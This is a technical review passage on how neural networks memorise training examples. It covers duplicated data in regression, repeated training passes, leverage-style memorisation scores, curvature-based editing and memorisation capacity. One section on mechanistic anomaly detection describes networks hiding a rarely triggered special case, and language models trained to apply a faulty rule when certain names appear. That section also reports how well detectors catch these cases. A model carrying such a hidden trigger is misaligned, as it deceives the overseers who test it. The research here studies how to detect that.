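Chudnovsky and colleagues also obtained a peak in linear regression by adding copies of examples to the training set, so the peak is not specific to transformers. The model is given n inputs, but the target also depends on inputs that are omitted. The contribution of the omitted inputs has variance s² and acts as the residual E, although the data contain no random noise.

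If U examples occur once and d examples occur R times each, the dataset has T = U + dR rows. The error in the fitted coefficients is (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE, as in regression without duplicates, but the copies affect (XᵀX)⁻¹ and XᵀE differently.

Let C_u be the matrix XᵀX for the U examples that appear once, and let C_d be the same matrix for one copy of each of the d repeated examples. Each repeated example appears R times, so the matrix for the full dataset is C_u + RC_d.

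The typical size of XᵀE depends on how the residuals add up. Residuals of different examples are independent and partly cancel, so the sum of R of them has variance Rs². Copies of the same example share one residual, so R copies sum to R times that residual, which has variance R²s². The variance of XᵀE is therefore s²(C_u + R²C_d).

Combining the two gives the expected test error:

s² [1 + tr((C_u + RC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + R²C_d) (C_u + RC_d)⁻¹)]

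where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a table. The 1 is the error that even the best coefficients would make, and the rest is the extra error from fitting a finite training set.

In the simplest case, the only input always equals 1, so the regression computes an average. With 100 different examples, the extra error is s²/100. If 90 examples occur once and another occurs ten times, the extra error is (90 + 100)/100² = 0.019 times s². The training set still has 100 rows, but the average is only about as accurate as an average of 53 different examples.

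For a fixed set of repeated examples, additional copies never reduce the test error. Each direction in the space of inputs contributes in proportion to

(1 + R²λ) / (1 + Rλ)²

where λ compares the spread of the repeated examples along that direction with the spread of the single ones. The slope of this expression with respect to R is 2λ(R − 1)/(1 + Rλ)³, which is never negative when R is 1 or more. Chudnovsky and colleagues describe the error as rising and then falling with R when the numbers of single and repeated examples stay fixed, but their formula only rises. The peak appears when the total number of repeated rows is fixed, as in their language models, so that more copies mean fewer different examples.

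With n = 100 inputs and 10,000 rows, a tenth of them repeated, the formula gives approximately these values:

| Copies of each repeated example (R) | Different repeated examples (d) | Extra test error, in units of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.019 |

If the inputs have variance 1, an example has a squared length of about n. Its R copies therefore put a weight of about Rn on the example's own direction, while the U single examples put a weight of about U on the same direction. When Rn is much smaller than U, the single examples largely determine the fit. When Rn is much larger than U, the fit passes almost exactly through the repeated example, and more copies change little there, but they reduce the number of different repeated examples, so the fit is wrong in fewer directions. The fit is worst near R = U/n, which is 90 here.

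This is almost the same condition as Jermyn's R > T/n. Both compare the total weight of one repeated example with what the rest of the training set contributes to a single direction. But in the toy network the stored example removes a feature, whereas in the regression it distorts coefficients that the model keeps.

Chudnovsky and colleagues checked their formula against simulated regressions, which matched it closely. The worst number of repeated examples also grew with n, and they compare this to larger language models peaking at larger pools. The analogy doesn't extend to the exponents. If the repeated share is fixed, the worst R in the regression is proportional to T/n, so it should rise with longer training, but in the language models it did not. If n stands for the number of parameters and T grows in proportion to it, the worst R should also be the same for all model sizes, but in the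 language models it fell almost as 1/N. The regression therefore explains why there is a peak, but not where it occurs in a language model.

### Repeating the whole training set

Developers who have run out of new text may train on their whole collection several times. According to earlier work that several of the 2026 studies build on, up to about four passes work almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Further passes do increasing harm, and how soon the harm begins depends on the type of model.

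*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary, or dense, transformers with mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one part of each layer with many parallel versions, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters in total than it uses for any one token. Jha and colleagues matched the models by parameters used per token, from 80 million to 1 billion. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so more passes over the data meant fewer different tokens.

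The dense models began to do slightly worse at eight passes, and the mixture-of-experts models at four. Averaged over 11 collections of test text, the smallest models had these losses:

| Passes through the data | Dense, 82 million parameters | Mixture of experts, 244 million in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.81 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 5.48 | 6.32 |

The mixture of experts did better when trained on new text and much worse after 32 passes over the same text. These results are averages over five random starting points, and they varied far less between starting points than between models. How fast a model deteriorates seems to depend on its total number of parameters, not the number it uses per token. A dense model with 194 million parameters responded to repetition roughly like mixtures of experts with totals of 158 million and 244 million, although these use only about 80 million per token.

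At extremely high repeat counts, the test loss fell again. The total amount of training was fixed, so more repeats meant a smaller dataset, and this is double descent with dataset size. When Jha and colleagues increased the repeat count to about a million, which left only around 1,500 different tokens, the loss levelled off and then rose once more. In some heavily repeated runs, the test loss also rose to a peak and then fell during training.

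They also investigated why mixtures of experts overfit more. The routers' choices settled early. When training was 10% complete, about 60% of test tokens in the smallest models already went to the same first-choice expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore received nearly the same small part of the repeated text each time. Removing a single expert did 1.1 times as much damage after 32 passes as after one in models with 16 experts, and 2.3 times as much in models with 128.

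Dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network's activity to zero during training, greatly reduced the harm. With strong dropout, mixtures of experts did better than dense models even at 64 passes. Dropout made the experts less specialised but did not loosen the routing, so Jha and colleagues think the main problem is what each expert learns rather than which tokens it receives.

Weight decay made almost no difference in the runs by Jha and colleagues, although it removed the bump in the toy network. This may be because it shrank their weights too little. Each update shrinks the weights in proportion to the step size, and the effect accumulates over training. Their smallest models trained for about 4,000 updates with small steps, so even their strongest setting, 0.4, shrank the weights about as much in total as the toy network's default of 0.01. The setting that removed the toy network's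 bump, 1.0, had roughly 70 times that effect. Jha and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lovelace and colleagues in which a tenfold increase in weight decay reduced a measure of overfitting by about 70% at high repeat counts.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount. Test loss reached its minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose steadily until training stopped at 100 passes, with no second descent. The minimum shows only when further passes stop helping, so it doesn't mean that 16 passes are as good as 16 times as much text.

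They then altered the text slightly on each pass. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the correct next token, lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to pass 28. Combining a lower replacement rate with some training on reversed text and some prediction of later tokens lowered the minimum to 3.805. With these changes the model rarely receives the same input twice, which probably makes it harder to store a passage as a single fixed pattern.

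The kind of text also matters, but results differ on how much. Jha and colleagues found nearly the same deterioration with web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles when they trained on each alone. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) mixed specialised text with web pages and found large differences. Repeated mathematical text could largely replace new mathematical text, but repeating Wikipedia articles more than twice did clear harm. The mixing may explain the difference. When Jha and colleagues added new web pages to repeated scientific papers, the papers could be repeated more often before the loss on scientific text rose much. The same web pages did not help with repeated code, which resembles web pages less than scientific papers do.

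The number of useful passes may also depend on the amount of text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) calculates how much new data would give the same result as repeated passes in linear regression. At first, each pass is worth nearly as much as a fresh dataset of the same size. The total benefit then levels off at a value that grows with the logarithm of the dataset size, or as a power of it when some features are much more common than others. Jha and colleagues saw no change when they used four times as much text. This is compatible with logarithmic growth, because quadrupling a billion tokens increases the logarithm by less than 7%.

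Repetition can also help. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), small transformers learned three mathematical tasks better from a smaller set of examples seen more often. Repetition sped up learning to find greatest common divisors, made modular multiplication learnable, and let smaller models learn to calculate eigenvalues. Showing a small random subset more often than the rest had similar effects. One possible reason comes from the regression formula, in which the harm from copies is proportional to s², the variance of what the model cannot explain. An exact arithmetic rule leaves nothing unexplained once the model has found it, whereas ordinary text always contains details that no general rule predicts.

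### Copies and the size of the corpus

Jermyn's rule can also be written as R/T > 0.4/n, which makes memorisation depend on the share of the training set that an example's copies take up. A text that occurs ten times should then be easier to memorise in a small corpus than in a large one. *Hubble* (2025) introduced language models that allow a direct test. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies, chats and test questions at random places. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed other occurrences from the corpus.

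In total, the inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Both shares are far below the 3% at which Hernandez and colleagues saw serious harm, and the models did as well on general tests as models trained without the insertions. So the experiment measures how well a model remembers particular texts, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how repetition affects its predictions for other texts.

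On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens retained less than the one trained on 100 billion with the same number of copies. This is the direction Jermyn's rule predicts. The rule also predicts that a corpus five times as large requires five times as many copies, but the experiment can test this only roughly because the copy numbers increase in steps of four.

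The threshold also depends on the measure of memorisation. For passages from Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus had a detectably lower loss at four copies, but it reproduced noticeably more of the text word for word only at 16. With 16 copies of a made-up biography, someone who knew most of its details could almost always recover a missing one from this model, while someone who knew only the name was much less successful.

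The 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models. Jermyn's rule does not cover this difference, because it includes the number of features but not the size of the network. Jermyn fitted the rule only to networks with two hidden dimensions.

The timing of the copies also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted all the copies during one part of training. If the copies came only in the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them. If they came only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than when they were spread throughout training. The copies were equally frequent in both cases, so their share of the corpus is not enough to predict what a language model will memorise.

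The toy network could not show this effect because every update used the whole training set, so copies of an example only increased its weight relative to the others. A language model that makes one pass over its corpus is trained on a text only once per copy, and can lose what it stored before the next copy appears.

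## Finding memorised examples in a trained network

Researchers know the training examples, although nobody has a list of the features in realistic data. In a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Olah used the training examples to look for memorised ones in a network that classifies handwritten digits.

### Maximal data dimensionality

The plain dimensionality of an example measures how little other examples share the direction of its hidden vector. This identifies memorised examples in the toy network, where the hidden vector of a stored example has its own direction. In a realistic network, Olah expected even a memorised example to activate some generalising features. Its hidden vector would then point largely in a direction that many other examples share, which would lower its score.

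Olah therefore let the direction vary and took the one in which the example stands out most:

D*ᵢ = sup_v (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Here sup_v means the largest value over all directions v. The numerator measures how strongly example i is present along v, and the denominator sums the same quantity over all training examples. Olah called the result maximal data dimensionality. Setting v = hᵢ gives the plain score, so D* is never lower than that score. It also can't exceed 1, because the numerator is one of the terms in the denominator.

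Take three examples that share a feature of strength 2, the third of which also has a component of its own:

| Example | Hidden vector | Plain dimensionality | D* | Best direction v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 | (1, −2) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 | (1, −2) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 0.44 | 1 | (0, 1) |

The first two examples have no activity along (0, 1), so the third gets the full score. The gap widens with more examples. If 99 examples have the vector (2, 0) and one has (2, 1), the plain score is 0.010 for each of the 99 and 0.016 for the other, while D* is 0.010 and 1.

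### A formula that replaces the search

Hobbhahn, who followed up Olah's comment, searched for the best v by gradient-based optimisation. The search took about five hours for 50,000 digits when run one example at a time, and about a minute when run in parallel. Hobbhahn warned that an unfinished search gives a curve that looks meaningful but leads to wrong conclusions.

An exact formula makes the search unnecessary. Let H = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, a square table with one row and one column per hidden unit. The denominator is then vᵀHv. Suppose first that H has an inverse, and set w = H^½v, where H^½ is the symmetric table whose square is H and whose eigenvalues are positive. The ratio becomes

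(w · H^(−½)hᵢ)² / ‖w‖²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their squared lengths, and it reaches that value when the vectors are parallel. The largest possible ratio is therefore the squared length of H^(−½)hᵢ, which gives

D*ᵢ = hᵢᵀH⁺hᵢ

The best direction is v = H⁺hᵢ, where H⁺ is the inverse of H if H is invertible. If the hidden vectors don't span the whole space, H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts H only on the subspace they span. In the example with three vectors, H has the rows (12, 2) and (2, 1), and the formula reproduces the scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

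Statisticians call this quantity the leverage score. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) lists both the formula and the maximum over directions as standard facts. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) states that a score reaches 1 if part of the vector is at right angles to all the other vectors.

The scores also have a fixed total, the trace of H⁺H. This equals the rank of H, which is the number of independent directions that the hidden vectors span. With many more examples than hidden units, the rank is normally the number of "live" units, meaning those that respond to at least some examples. This explains why Hobbhahn, on Olah's advice, could compare the sum of the scores with the number of live units to check whether a search had finished.

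### Tests on handwritten digits

Olah's network had one hidden layer of 512 units and learned to classify digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Most training images had roughly the same D*, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest scores were almost 100 times the typical one, and the digits with those scores tended to look odd. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorised these images and handled them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

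If no unit was dead, the scores add up to 512, so their average was 512/60,000, or about 0.0085, if Olah used all 60,000 training images. A score 100 times as high would be 0.85, close to the maximum of 1, and would mean that the digit had one direction in the hidden space almost to itself.

Hobbhahn reproduced the curve with small deviations on 50,000 digits. The images had to be rescaled to the same length, because otherwise thickly drawn digits received high scores simply for having many dark pixels. Several results suggest that D* measures something stable. Networks of the same size with different random starting weights ranked the digits similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.87 for every pair (1 would mean identical order). Networks with different numbers of hidden units gave curves of nearly the same shape, and their rankings agreed more closely when their sizes were more similar.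 Zeros scored higher than ones on average, as one would expect if ones vary less.

In the toy network, D* also changed as the network switched from storing examples to learning features. The scores were high and nearly equal when there were few training examples, but lower and less even when there were many, with the highest scores on the examples that contained learned features.

Other results were harder to reconcile with memorisation:

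- Hobbhahn expected the training digits that a network still got wrong to have low scores, since the network had evidently not stored them. They were spread evenly over the whole range. In networks stopped at various levels of accuracy, errors were even slightly more common among the high scores.
- Stronger weight decay should discourage memorising, yet it barely changed the curve, and the small change was in the opposite direction to the one Hobbhahn expected.
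- The curve was almost the same before training as after it, and so was the ranking of the digits.

The last result is the most serious, because a network with random weights has not memorised anything.

### Memorised or merely unusual?

The formula explains part of this. Multiplying all hidden vectors by the same number leaves D* unchanged, so weight decay has no effect on the scores if it only shrinks the activations. Any invertible linear transformation of the hidden vectors also leaves D* unchanged. If the hidden layer had no ReLU and at least as many units as the images have pixels, almost any choice of weights would give exactly the leverage scores of the raw images. The digit network has a ReLU and only 512 units for 784 pixels, so this does not apply exactly, but random weights probably preserve much of what makes an image unusual.

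Olah pointed out that D* is closely related to a likelihood. If one fits a Gaussian distribution centred on zero to the hidden vectors, the log-likelihood of example i is a constant minus TD*ᵢ/2. Ranking examples by D* therefore ranks them by how improbable their hidden vectors are under this Gaussian.

The score relates more directly to memorisation in regression. If the hidden vectors are fixed and a linear output layer is fitted to the targets by least squares, D*ᵢ is the amount by which the prediction for example i changes when that example's target changes by 1. Leaving the example out of the training set multiplies the error on it by 1/(1 − D*ᵢ). This increases the error by less than 1% for a typical digit with a score of 0.0085, and almost sevenfold for an example with a score of 0.85.

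So a high D* means that the output layer could easily memorise the example. Whether it needs to depends on the target, which the formula does not include. An oddly drawn 4, for example, may still be recognisable from the other 4s. Statisticians make the same distinction between leverage and influence. A point far from the others has high leverage, but it changes a fitted line only if it lies off the line that the others define. Oddly drawn digits score high and are harder to classify, which would also explain Hobbhahn's misclassified digits.

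The evidence so far therefore supports D* as a detector of unusual inputs, some of which the network may have memorised. Two experiments could help show whether D* measures memorisation or only unusualness. The first, requested by a commenter in an online discussion, is to plot the curve for digits that the network was not trained on. A new digit with hidden vector h would score q/(1 + q) if it were added to the training set, where q = hᵀH⁺h (provided h lies in the directions that the training examples already span). If odd new digits scored as high as odd training digits, D* would not be measuring memorisation. The second experiment is to give ordinary-looking digits wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Neither Olah's comment nor Hobbhahn's follow-up includes these tests.

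*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) reports a related comparison, in which the plain dimensionality of examples did not distinguish networks trained on ordinary data from networks trained on shuffled data. The paper did not test D*, which might have done better.

### Special cases and superposition

Olah's larger purpose in looking for odd digits was mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to detect from a network's internal activity when it is producing an output for a different reason than usual. For example, a network could behave well on everything its developers test but contain a hidden special case that a rare input triggers. A digit that the network classifies by a stored exception would be a harmless example of such a special case.

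Olah did not expect most special cases to be so easy to find. He pointed to Jermyn's network, which stores a repeated example in superposition with four generalising features. If the five arrows form a regular pentagon, the two arrows next to the stored example's arrow add up to one that points in the same direction and is 0.62 times as long. A rare but legitimate combination of two features can then look like a weaker activation of the special case. In two dimensions, one can work around this by looking at the plot. In a large network, Olah argued, one would have to recover the separate features from their overlapping directions, so anomaly detection would require solving superposition. He guessed, with much uncertainty, that superposition is the hardest problem in understanding how networks work internally, and that anomaly detection is therefore not much easier than solving the field as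 a whole.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that a detector only has to report that something atypical has happened, without identifying the feature responsible or the direction that represents it. Ordinary training, the commenter noted, already finds weights that use overlapping features without anyone listing them. A similar process might learn an implicit explanation of a network's behaviour on trusted inputs and adapt it to each new one, though the commenter admitted that learning an explanation for every new input would be very inefficient without shortcuts. Olah answered that any method that can tell whether a feature is active could be used to recover the features, so it would in effect have solved superposition. They disagree mostly about whether an implicit solution counts, which affects what research to pursue.

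Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule prompts among hard questions with new names.

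One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which is essentially D* measured from the average activation instead of zero. Johnston and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that a random anomalous prompt ranks above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. For most kinds of arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly so. On questions about city populations and about sentiment, the detectors averaged 0.49 and 0.53, even though Llama had learned both behaviours.

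Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to undo superposition by splitting activations into many rarely active features. On Llama they scored 0.73 to 0.74, no better than the plain activations. This is only weak evidence against Olah's view. The autoencoders came from the original model, so they may have had no feature for a behaviour it learned later, and the anomalies were general faulty rules rather than single stored examples.

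### Measuring how fragile an example is

A memorised answer may depend on precise weights that no other example helps to keep in place. Small changes to the weights should then damage it more than an answer based on widely used features. *Interpreting Complexity*, a blog post, uses this idea to score each example. The method repeatedly adds a little noise to a trained network's weights, while gradient steps and a pull towards the original weights keep the overall loss low. The score is based on the average rise in that example's loss.

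The post reports a test with wrong labels, which has not yet been done for D*. A classifier with 256 hidden units was trained on MNIST digits, 10% of which had wrong labels, until it fitted nearly all the digits. The mislabelled digits had clearly higher scores. A simple linear model identified them with over 95% accuracy by using the whole sequence of loss changes rather than only their average. These images look no stranger than the rest, so the method must have detected something about how the network had fitted them.

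The post then describes fine-tuning GPT-Neo, a language model, on simple children's stories and a few planted sentences with strange endings, such as long runs of digits. In its table of 11 texts, the four planted ones scored between 270 and 364 and the seven ordinary ones between 170 and 217. This result is less convincing because the planted texts were highly unusual, and the post notes that simpler methods can also find such obvious outliers. Also, a model normally has a very low loss on text it has memorised, but before any noise was added, the loss on the planted texts was no lower than on the ordinary stories.

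Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and change the input. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how sharply an image generator's loss curves as an image's pixels change. They trained generators on sets of 128 to 10,240 images. The average curvature on training images rose as the generators began to reproduce them. With faces, the average curvature on held-out images diverged from the average on training images just as copying accelerated. With ImageNet photographs, the held-out loss kept falling throughout, so it did not indicate that copying had begun.

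The curvature at a single image, however, did not predict how often a generator copied that image. For individual images, Sule and colleagues propose training one generator with the image and one without it, then measuring how much more likely the first is to produce it. This measure separates memorised images from merely unusual ones by definition, but it takes a lot of computation because each image needs a new training run. They proved bounds that link the measure to the curvature at the image in the generator trained without it. Like leverage, that curvature describes how susceptible an image is to memorisation before any has occurred.

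### Curvature averaged over many examples

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in the weights as a whole instead of scoring one example at a time. The curvature of the loss along a direction in weight space measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum in that direction. Earlier work had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, but when curvature is averaged over many examples, memorisation is associated with low curvature.

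Suppose moving the weights in one direction affects a single memorised example out of 1,000, with a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the others. The average curvature is 0.1. A direction that affects every example, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Directions that support memorised text should therefore be among the flattest. Goodfire's summary of its own research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, gives the same explanation.

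An exact calculation of all curvatures is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each table of weights W it needs two smaller tables:

- A, the average of aaᵀ, where a is the activity entering W.
- G, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of W.

The eigenvectors of A and G split W into components. The component for eigenvector i of G and eigenvector j of A has an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ, the product of their eigenvalues.

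If the hidden vectors are the input to W, A is simply H/T, which links this method to Olah's. Written with the eigenvectors vⱼ of A,

D*ᵢ = (1/T) Σⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)² / μⱼ

An example has a high D* if it is active along directions with a small μⱼ, where the training examples as a whole are barely active. K-FAC adds G, so unlike D*, it also accounts for whether the rest of the model responds to what the weights produce.

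The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a language model whose training text is public. The researchers collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, predicted the next 48 exactly. In one layer, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

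They then edited three of the model's 32 layers. In two of the weight tables in each layer they kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, which learns from a list of memorised passages which individual weights to switch off, and with a method that removes the weakest singular directions of the weights without using any data. The table shows how often the model still recited a text exactly, and its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text:

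| Model | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular directions | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

None of the methods used the quotations for training or tuning, so the second column shows how well each one generalises to other memorised text. The curvature edit did much better there than BalancedSubnet, which suggests that different memorised texts use similar parts of the weights. But removing weak singular directions worked almost as well, with slightly lower perplexity. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit had a clearer lead, leaving 28% of the quotations against 40%, though its perplexity was higher than BalancedSubnet's. The curvature edit still needed some known memorised passages, which the researchers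 used to choose which layers to edit.

Better evidence comes from an image classifier with 86 million parameters, trained on photographs of which 10% had random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the wrong label it had learned for 81.6% of the randomly labelled photographs and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, these shares were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new photographs had risen from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing singular directions instead suppressed the wrong labels equally well, but the share given their true label was lower, at 58.9%. The network had evidently learned general features for the randomly labelled photographs too, but the memorised labels had overridden them.

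### What else the flat directions contain

The edit affected the language model's abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely changed on common kinds of facts, such as the largest city of a country, but fell by 78% on who runs which company.

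Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model has memorised individual sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Low average curvature shows that a component matters for few examples, but not that it stores them. D* is similarly ambiguous, because a direction specific to one example may hold a memory of that example or only reflect its unusual appearance.

The edit also suppresses recitation but does not reliably erase the memorised text. Changing the position of the prompt raised the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring memorised passages back. Goodfire describes the method as not yet mature and sometimes heavy-handed.

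Other researchers have used the flat directions to add information instead of removing it. *CrispEdit* (2026) changes what a language model has learned by projecting each update onto low-curvature directions, again found with K-FAC, to preserve the model's other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines both learning and unlearning to such directions. If their curvature is at most κ, a weight change ΔW along them raises the estimated loss on everything else by at most κ‖ΔW‖²/2, where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared changes. A model can therefore learn a new fact along these directions with little effect on the rest, which may be why training puts rarely used facts there.

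## How much a small transformer can memorise

D* and curvature can point to examples that a network may have memorised, but neither measures how much it has stored in total. That requires a definition of memorisation whose scores can be added up across examples, and the most common definitions do not produce such scores.

### Definitions of memorisation

The usual test for memorisation is verbatim extraction, in which a researcher gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. Merullo and colleagues did this with prompts of 64 tokens. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) distinguishes verbatim from approximate memorisation, which allows slight variations, and lists several narrower definitions.

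Extraction is a simple test of memorisation, and it detects the kind of copying that matters for privacy and copyright. But it can give both false positives and false negatives. A model can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" without having stored any particular document, and a model that has stored nearly all of a long passage fails the test if it gets one word wrong.

Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with and without an example, as Sule and colleagues proposed for image generators. The days of the week score about zero because both groups of models predict them about equally well. The measure takes a lot of compute and describes the average result of a training procedure rather than one particular network. It also misses memorisation of a text that appears many times in the training data, unless the researcher removes all the copies together.

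Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define memorisation in terms of compression in *How much do language models memorize?*. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a text of probability p, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes.

Let H(X) be the number of bits needed to describe the training data X, Θ̂ the trained model, and Θ the true source of the data. The total memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves:

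H(X) − H(X | Θ̂)

Unintended memorisation is what the trained model still saves for someone who already knows the source:

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

The rest of the total is generalisation, meaning information about the source and not about these particular examples. In practice, a reference model stands in for the source. If it gives a text x the probability q(x) and the trained model gives it p(x), the unintended memorisation of x is

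log₂ max(p(x), q(x)) − log₂ q(x)

The maximum appears because someone with both models can use whichever gives the shorter code, so the result is never negative.

Suppose that a sentence takes 300 bits to encode without any model, 100 bits with the reference model and 40 bits with the trained model. The trained model saves 260 bits, of which 200 are generalisation and 60 are unintended memorisation. The days of the week again score about zero, while a passage recalled with one wrong word still keeps most of its memorisation score. The method's weak point is the reference model, because nobody knows the true source of real text, and a poor stand-in makes general knowledge of the language look like memorisation.

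### Filling a transformer with random sequences

Random data remove this problem. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The ideal reference model gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, which costs 11 bits, so a sequence costs 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No sequence contains information about any other, so every bit that a trained model saves is unintended memorisation. For T training sequences, the total is

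Σᵢ (704 + log₂ p(xᵢ))

They trained GPT-style transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it, on larger and larger sets of these sequences. For each model, the total information memorised rose with the number of sequences and then levelled off. The level it reached, the model's memorisation capacity, was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

One model with 6.86 million parameters held 2.51 × 10⁷ bits, or about 3.7 bits per parameter. That is enough for some 35,000 complete sequences of 704 bits, at roughly 190 parameters each, but the model could also hold partial information about more sequences. If it held the same total for a training set of 350,000 sequences, it would have an average of only about 72 bits of information about each 704-bit sequence. An extraction test might then find nothing, even though the model held as much information as before.

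That model used bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Across models, average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16 and 3.83 in the 32-bit format float32. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised capacity by only 9%.

### Test loss when the model is full

Morris and colleagues also found double descent. Test loss peaked when the information content of the training set passed the model's capacity, both with random sequences and with ordinary text. This threshold is about 3.6 bits of data per parameter, whereas the threshold in linear regression is one example per parameter.

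An earlier version of *How much can language models memorize?* suggests that a model whose capacity is full can no longer store each example separately, so it has to share information between examples, and that this leads to generalisation. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 keeps this account, stating that unintended memorisation decreases once the capacity is full, as the models begin to generalise.

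This can't be the reason for the second descent on random sequences, which have nothing useful in common. No model can average fewer than 11 bits per token on new random sequences. A higher test loss means the model is making confident predictions without any basis, and a larger training set can at best bring the loss back down to 11. The toy network's test loss similarly rose above 1, the loss of a network that outputs only zeros, and then came back down.

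The explanation is more plausible for text, which does have patterns to share. The toy network provides a check because the information in its training examples is easy to estimate. Specifying which ten of the 10,000 features an example contains takes about 111 bits, ignoring their sizes. The network has 30,000 parameters, so thirty stored examples take up about 0.1 bits per parameter. The polygons began to break down at about 100 examples in Jermyn's runs and 700 in the original ones, or 0.4 and 2.6 bits per parameter. These values are close to the estimates for transformers, though this may be a coincidence.

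But the toy network started to learn features only well past that point. The ten-appearances rule puts the switch at 10,000 examples, which contain about 37 bits per parameter, far more than the network could store. The network stopped storing examples accurately when it ran out of room, but it learned features only once they recurred often enough. In ordinary text, common words and phrases recur thousands of times before even a small model is full, so experiments with text do not show whether running out of room or recurrence matters. Varying how often patterns recur, while keeping the total information fixed, would separate the two.

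A model can also generalise before its capacity is full. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division with numbers that wrap around at a prime. For the prime 113, half of the division table contains about 43,000 bits, treating the answers as random. They measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter using the method of Morris and colleagues, so a model with about 55,000 parameters should be able to store that half. But models with estimated capacities well above the information in their training data generalised at once, without first memorising the answers. A shortage of capacity is therefore not necessary for a network to generalise, and the toy model shows that it is not sufficient either.

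### Memorisation that speeds up

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also used random data, but made some sequences much more common than others. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, ranked them, and presented the sequence of rank k with a probability proportional to 1/k. They trained 12-layer and one-layer transformers, and counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

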